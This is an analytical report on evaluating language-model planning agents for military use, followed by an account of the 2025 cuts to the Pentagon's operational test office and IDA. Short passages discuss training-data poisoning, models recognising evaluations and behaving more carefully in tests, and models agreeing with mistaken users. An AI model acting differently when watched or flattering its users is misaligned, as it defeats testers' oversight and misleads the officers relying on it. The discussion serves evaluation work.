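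Some parts of a plan still have correct answers. A program can check the fuel arithmetic, compare each vehicle's weight with the bridge's limit, and confirm that every document the agent cites exists. These checks would catch many dangerous errors, but a plan that passed them all could still have the brigade cross at the most obvious place.

Testers need judges to score the rest. O'Brien considers a second language model suitable for scoring simple tasks with one correct answer, but prefers a panel of human experts for summaries and reasoning. An automatic judge's errors become part of the score. Suppose it passes 95% of good plans and 30% of bad ones, because they read well. An agent whose plans are good 70% of the time would score 75.5%, and one with good plans 90% of the time would score 88.5%. The real difference of 20 points would appear as 13. Testers can correct for this if they know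 the judge's error rates, but to measure those rates they need experts to grade a sample of the same plans.

Testers who compare the agent with current practice don't need a perfect standard. Project Maven, which used AI to find objects in drone video, had no formal performance requirements for its models. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), users accepted each model when they and the project team agreed that it performed adequately compared with existing systems without AI. A brigade could similarly have staffs plan crossings with and without the agent, then ask experts to grade the plans without knowing which ones used it.

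If 60% of plans were acceptable without the agent and 80% with it, testers would need about 80 plans of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence. Eight staffs each writing one plan a day would need 20 working days to produce those 160 plans, which is most of the 30 days that the strategy allows.

### Scenarios the model has not read

Testers can meet the assumption that the test data are new, but they have to write the data themselves. Developers train commercial language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include published tests and their answers. If it does, a model can score well by repeating those answers. O'Brien therefore recommends a custom set of test questions.

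A famous historical river crossing would be a poor test of the planning agent, because the model was probably trained on several accounts of it. Changing the names might not help much. A new crossing, with an invented river and newly written orders, would be much better. To confirm by inspection that the manual's independent test set is independent of a commercial model's training data, the department would need all of that data from the developer, which it may be unable to get. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new scenarios after the developer has finished training, and they can reuse the scenarios on the next version if they keep them private.

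Training on uncurated text creates another problem that new scenarios don't solve. The National Academies' *Emerging AI Technologies and Future T&E Implications* (2023) warns that an enemy could plant a weakness in a model by posting material online that it expects developers to collect. The National Academies committee considered such attacks almost impossible to detect. A test set is unlikely to include the particular input that exposes the weakness.

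### Whether a test resembles use

The assumption that behaviour in tests represents behaviour in use is also weaker for language models, which can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated. A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, and human crews also know when they are being tested. But if an agent behaves more carefully in tests than in ordinary work, its score will overstate its reliability, and more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

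The National Academies committee found that controlled tests generally give over-optimistic results for AI. One ordinary reason is that test questions tend to be clear and complete, whereas a tired officer may type half a question, use a local abbreviation and assume the agent knows about yesterday's orders.

The officer's behaviour may change as well. Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI aid that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If the controllers can't understand a recommendation in time, they may learn to ignore the aid, or they may follow it without understanding. A brigade staff reading a long plan at three in the morning would face the same choice, and a daytime test with rested officers might not reveal it.

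Testers could reduce the gap by using requests from real staff work in the test, then comparing the agent's test results with a graded sample of its work after fielding. If the agent cited the wrong document in 2% of test plans and 8% of real ones, testers would know the test was too easy or too artificial, but not which.

### The case for extending the methods

Much of what IDA's statisticians do also applies to language models. O'Brien argues that evaluators can design experiments for these models once they know which conditions matter, and she lists dozens that might. The table adapts some of these conditions to the river crossing, using invented faults.

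| What testers vary | Settings | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption in the request | True, false | The agent accepts an officer's claim that a weak bridge can carry tanks |
| Where the answer is | In one document, spread over several, nowhere | It invents a weight limit instead of admitting that it has none |
| State of the documents | Consistent, contradictory | It follows an order that a later one replaced |
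| Wording of the request | Plain, full of jargon, with typing errors | It misreads an abbreviation |
| Time allowed | Normal, short | Officers stop checking its sources |

These settings make 72 combinations, few enough to test without the shortcuts of a designed experiment. The false assumption deserves particular attention because developers commonly use people's ratings to train language models, which O'Brien notes rewards a model for agreeing with its users. An agent that agrees with a mistaken officer is worse than one that simply lacks the answer, because it makes the officer more confident.

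Language models are also easy to run many times, but repeated answers to the same question are not independent trials. Suppose testers write 30 crossings and ask for ten plans for each. If none of the 300 plans has a serious fault, treating them as independent gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1%. But plans for the same crossing will tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the 300 plans provide about as much information as 37 independent ones, and the upper bound is closer to 8%. Writing more crossings would help much more than asking for more plans for each one.

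Licences limited to stated conditions may suit an agent even better than a drone, because software can prevent an agent from opening certain files or sending messages, while a drone can drift into a stronger wind than its licence allows. An authority could first let the agent find and quote documents, then draft plans, and only much later pass instructions to other systems. Each step would need its own evidence. Limits on access would be easy to enforce. Limits on subject matter would not, because an officer can ask the agent about anything.

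*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies assurance cases to AI in general, including generative AI. The main claim in each case is that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk, throughout its life. The paper calls for programmes to document foreseeable misuse and to reassess systems at regular intervals and after major changes. It says programmes may also have to document strategies for bounding generative AI, but it doesn't explain what those strategies should contain. It also leaves each programme to set its own standards for performance and risk.

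### The case that they cannot be extended far enough

The opposing argument, made in an article in War on the Rocks, is that no evaluation system can cover every tactical use of language models because the uses keep changing. A vehicle-recognition aid has one job, whereas the staff might ask the same agent to plan a crossing, summarise a treaty and draft a letter in one day. The article proposes making operators responsible for quality, chiefly by wording their requests carefully. That could improve many answers, but it leaves the testing to the people with the least time for it.

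Agents make the difficulty worse because they work in steps. If an agent takes 20 steps to produce a plan, gets each right 98% of the time and never corrects an error, only about 67% of its plans will be free of errors. Testing each kind of step separately would miss this, along with combinations of steps that nobody expected. Checks between steps could raise the share of error-free plans considerably, but testers would have to measure how many errors those checks catch.

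Finding the cause of a failure is also hard. The National Academies committee considered foundation models, which developers train on very large, general collections of data and then adapt to many tasks. If an adapted model fails, the fault may lie in the original model, in the adaptation or in how they interact. A flaw in the original can also spread to every application built on it. But each application needs less new testing than one built from scratch. Whether this saves work overall depends on how many flaws the tests of the original model miss.

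IDA's preferred remedy is to measure how a machine reaches its decisions, but this may be of limited help here. The brigade could log every document the agent opened and every tool it called, and testers could then see whether it had looked up the bridge's weight limit. They couldn't tell from the log why the model chose one crossing over another, and they would have to check any explanation the agent wrote.

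These objections are stronger against a general verdict that a language model is fit for military work than against permission for a narrow task, such as finding weight limits in an approved set of documents and quoting the source. That task has correct answers that staff can check, and a few hundred fresh questions would provide useful evidence. Judging whether the agent's plans are good enough for battle would require far more evidence, and a new model could make that evidence out of date before testers finished collecting it.

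### Research and proposals since 2023

The difficulty was foreseeable in 2023, when the National Academies committee named foundation models and generative AI among five areas likely to place the greatest demands on Air Force testing. The committee had found no measures of how large models affect the tasks people use them for, and noted that existing ways of testing them needed a great deal of human work. It recommended a senior official with authority over AI testing across the Air Force, independent red teams, and closer contact between designers, testers and users throughout a system's life. It also suggested placing some testers in operational units. A tester working alongside the brigade staff would see the hurried requests that a formal test leaves out.

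The March 2025 CNAS report gives similar advice about involving operators early and revising performance measures with them. It also recommends that contracts require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI that raises new testing concerns. Otherwise, a vendor could add a language model to ordinary planning software and testers might not know.

Research on language models has been under way for several years. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Chief Digital and AI Office had given Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a framework for testing them, including test sets for military tasks such as organising the findings of after-action reports. Later that year, *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, presented a prototype for testing both radio-signal models and language models. The operational test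 office excluded generative AI from the manual but was still interested in it, and helped to fund later work on language models at the center.

IDA lists tailored benchmarks for generative AI among its services. *Enhancing the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* says that IDA is developing its test methods to keep pace with research on language models. Benchmarks built for a specific use should be more informative than public ones. IDA's page gives no results, so it is hard to judge how far the work has gone.

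According to Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 required a team to oversee the assessment of AI models by June 2026 and to develop standards and test procedures for the whole department. He found that the services still set their own standards for how much evidence an assurance case needs, so one service can disregard another's certification, even for a similar use. He proposes a certification scheme with several tiers of assurance. For agents, the tier would have to depend on what the software is allowed to do as well as on its model, because letting the planning agent send orders would change the risk without changing the model.

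## Independent analysis after the 2025 cuts

Courtney's certification scheme would help only if each service trusted the evaluators behind the other services' certificates. Evaluators are independent if they are separate from the programme that wants the system, have access to the system's data, and are free to report bad results. The engineers who build a ground robot have its data but work for the company selling it, while a university researcher could publish anything about the robot but would probably never see its test logs.

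IDA provided the operational test office with analysts who worked for neither the manufacturers nor the armed services, and IDA's legal status let them see proprietary data. IDA also managed the office's test data repository. The freedom to report bad results came mostly from the laws that protect the office's Director, who reports to Congress. IDA has no such protection. Its sponsor had little reason to punish it for finding faults, but in 2025 the Secretary of Defense, who outranks the sponsor, stopped the funding.

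### The memorandum and the stoppage

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to drop every function that was redundant or not required by statute. Under the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), it would keep 30 civilian posts, with at most one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. Its senior executives went on leave immediately, and Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, took over the Director's duties.

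Hegseth also told contracting officers to end all support from contract staff within seven days. After 60 days, in late July, the office could request new support, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary. The order affected between 100 and 200 contract staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). The office had spent much of its money on contracts with IDA, MITRE, the defence contractor CACI and universities.

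In early June, IDA received a notice "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office. IDA's president, Norton Schwartz, told employees in a letter that the organisation could not sustain its staffing and that the loss of funding affected all of it. The letter appears in CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. That week, IDA confirmed that it had decided to shrink its workforce but had not yet dismissed anyone.

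The stoppage disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, GAO found, so access probably returned around early August. The date IDA's analysts went back to work is less clear. They were working on at least one of the office's subjects by January 2026, when IDA advertised a job assessing how well Navy ships survive attack and how lethal Navy missiles and torpedoes are (*Naval Warfare Analyst*, 2026).

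### How much IDA support remains

IDA still supports the office. GAO reported in June 2026 that IDA's Systems and Analyses Center provides the office with analysis under contract. The Operational Evaluation Division, which did most of this work before the cuts, still exists, and IDA announced its new director in April (*Breeana Anderson Named Director, Operational Evaluation Division*, 2026).

Public sources don't give the amount of support in late 2026, in either money or people. The published figures for the division's size, nearly 200 researchers and later 120 staff-years, measure different things, so they don't show how many people left. IDA's wider contract with the department doesn't show the amount of support either. It runs until June 2029 and could be worth $1.4 billion, according to GovConWire's *IDA Books $1.4B DOD Research and Test Support Services Contract*, but under a contract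 of this type the department orders work as needed, so that figure is a maximum.

The two groups that worked on AI faced different risks. Wojton and Porter's group belonged to the division that the operational test office mainly funded, whereas Tate and Sparrow's papers on licences and assurance cases had other sponsors. The June notice covered only tasks for the operational test office, so it did not cancel work for other sponsors. It could still have harmed that work indirectly, since the same organisation had to absorb the loss. There is no public record of who stayed in either group.

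The operational test office (DOT&E) still plans to work on AI but has lost the unit that seems closest to the subject. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the reorganisation eliminated a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E said testers must keep pace with autonomy and AI, and promised to overhaul test policies and manuals. It also plans to work with manufacturers to embed diagnostics in software, which resembles the internal instruments that Sparrow and colleagues wanted. The report's introduction names the Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence, not IDA, for statistical expertise, and mentions federally funded research centers only as a group.

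### What GAO found

GAO's June 2026 review counted the office's authorised civilian posts before the memorandum, just after it and seven months later.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
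| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Cyber assessment has regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare, which presumably covers most ground robots, has regained one of the 15 it lost. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), also drawing on GAO's review, gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The table may leave out some posts that the reorganisation abolished. The office lost two-thirds or three-quarters of its posts in the first month, depending on the starting figure.

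The oversight list had between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then shrank from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight, and a shortage of staff could have influenced those decisions. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, compared the lists itself for *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* and counted 99 removals. It included the Army's new rifle in that count, though the office's 2025 annual report has a chapter on the rifle.

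Even with the shorter list, each person has more work. There were about three programmes for every civilian post in May 2025 and nearly four by January 2026. The increase is much larger when contractors are counted. If 150 of them supported the office before the cuts, there was then roughly one programme for each civilian or contractor.

Action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They identified a gap in electronic warfare, a field in which IDA had studied how to test AI. The office also lost secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

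The action officers also worried about programmes that never reach the list, and warned that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid operational testing. This fast route for prototypes and new equipment bypasses many of the usual steps. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on the route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. The route would suit a developer who wanted to field an AI-enabled system quickly and update it often.

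### Relying on IDA's repository

The two months without data delayed reports and also hindered testing, because testers need detailed records of earlier runs to check an updated system for new failures or to combine old evidence with new. The people who knew those records best left at the same time. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), action officers told GAO that they lost access while trying to cover for departed colleagues.

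GAO asked whether the department should have its own repository. That would protect the data from another contract dispute, but the department would still need analysts under contract to work on the data. The department would also have to protect the manufacturers' secrets itself.

### Redundancy, speed and $300 million

A Pentagon spokesman told CNN that the changes would remove duplicated effort and return the operational test office to the oversight role set by law. The armed services run the tests and write the first evaluations, and the office then writes its own. A former senior defence official quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* thought the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services have strong testing organisations. The official would have worried more about a change in test standards.

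This view has some support among people who value the office. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense. He called it burdensome but said it added value, and he praised its contract engineers.

But a second evaluation is redundant only if it usually agrees with the first. The Army and the office disagreed about the Javelin missile, for example, and further testing exposed a launch fault. Cutting "non-statutory" work is also a poor way to reduce duplication in AI testing, because no statute specifically requires anyone to develop a trust questionnaire or a way to license a drone. Greg Zacharias, the office's former chief scientist, acknowledged that it performed unstated functions such as outreach on new testing technologies, and said the services lacked the people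 to do it.

Hegseth's argument about speed is harder to dismiss. Soldiers may die because a useful weapon arrives late, so a test that adds a year can do harm even if it finds no faults. In November 2025 he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But operational testing is meant to find faults before they appear in combat. Skipping it could reduce the risk that soldiers lack a weapon they need but increase the risk that the weapon fails. The department has published no estimate of either effect.

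Involving testers early could also save time. In a December 2025 review quoted in the Warren letter, GAO found that the department's policies did not consistently reflect this and other leading practices. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the department had addressed none of them by August 2026, according to the letter.

The claimed saving was more than $300 million a year, about 80% of the roughly $377 million that CBS News gives as the office's annual cost. If each civilian post cost $250,000 a year, cutting 96 of them would save only $24 million. The rest had to come from contracts and other spending, so most of the money the memorandum cut was for outside support. The actual saving is presumably smaller now that the office has regained 15 posts and some of IDA's help. Warren's office wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had supplied no analysis to justify the reorganisation.

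### The critics' predictions and the record so far

Zacharias said the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission after the cuts. Robert Behler, who led it during the first Trump administration, doubted that 30 people could do all the work required by law, especially the annual report. The office did publish that report in March 2026. About eight months of fiscal year 2025 came before the memorandum, so the office's output that year doesn't prove the critics wrong.

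The evidence on harm is limited too. GAO reported an increased risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case. Its evidence came largely from action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because an undocumented shortfall could take years to appear, and longer if it occurs only in conditions that troops seldom meet.

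The claim about motive concerns Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defence system. Bertrand reported in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing* that the office put the system on its oversight list at the end of April 2025, about a month before the cuts. Days after the listing, the Department of Government Efficiency, then associated with Elon Musk, asked the office for a meeting. A defence official believed the administration feared what independent tests would find. The Pentagon spokesman said the decision had nothing to do with Golden Dome. The timing makes the official's suspicion understandable, but it doesn't establish why Hegseth made the cuts.

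### Test reports leave public view

On 30 July 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them. An official said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

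The concern is plausible, because a harmless-looking detail can become useful when software connects it with hundreds of others. But removing old reports gives little protection against an adversary that has already copied them. The files themselves were still on the department's site on 17 August, according to POGO, which has put copies online.

The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no special handling. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross argued in their August letter that Congress also intended the public to see it. Without a public website, the office can still report bad results to Congress, but outside researchers lose a way to check whether its verdicts have become rarer or more lenient since the cuts.

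### What Congress has done

Congress has tried to protect the office's budget, including funds for centers like IDA. According to the Warren letter, Section 904 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. It also covers resources for contracts with federally funded research centers. Warren and Norcross contend that the department is not meeting these requirements. The section addresses the weakness that the 2025 stoppage exposed, but how much money is enough remains open to dispute, and a budget request does not ensure that a particular group of researchers keeps its work.

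In the spending act for 2026, Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The report was overdue in May. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should write middle-tier programmes into the office's legal remit and whether the office's deputy directors should again be senior executives. The reorganisation had given those roles to lower-ranking action officers, who had less standing with the generals and admirals whose programmes they assessed. According to Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker, the House defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 includes a section on the deputy directors.

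### Vacant posts in responsible AI

Like the operational test office, the Chief Digital and AI Office was short of people to check AI. Officials told GAO that its Responsible AI Division builds trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to GAO's October findings, reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

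The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration would have helped to solve problems they had during the gap. For example, while the Air Force was setting up its own rules, it had trouble learning what other organisations did.

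The council stopped meeting months before Hegseth's memorandum, so the cuts to the operational test office cannot have caused the lapse. The vacancies may still add to the effect of the cuts. Individual services and agencies carry out most responsible AI work, and a central staff of three can give them little help with an unfamiliar test and is unlikely to notice when two of them repeat the same mistake. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council.
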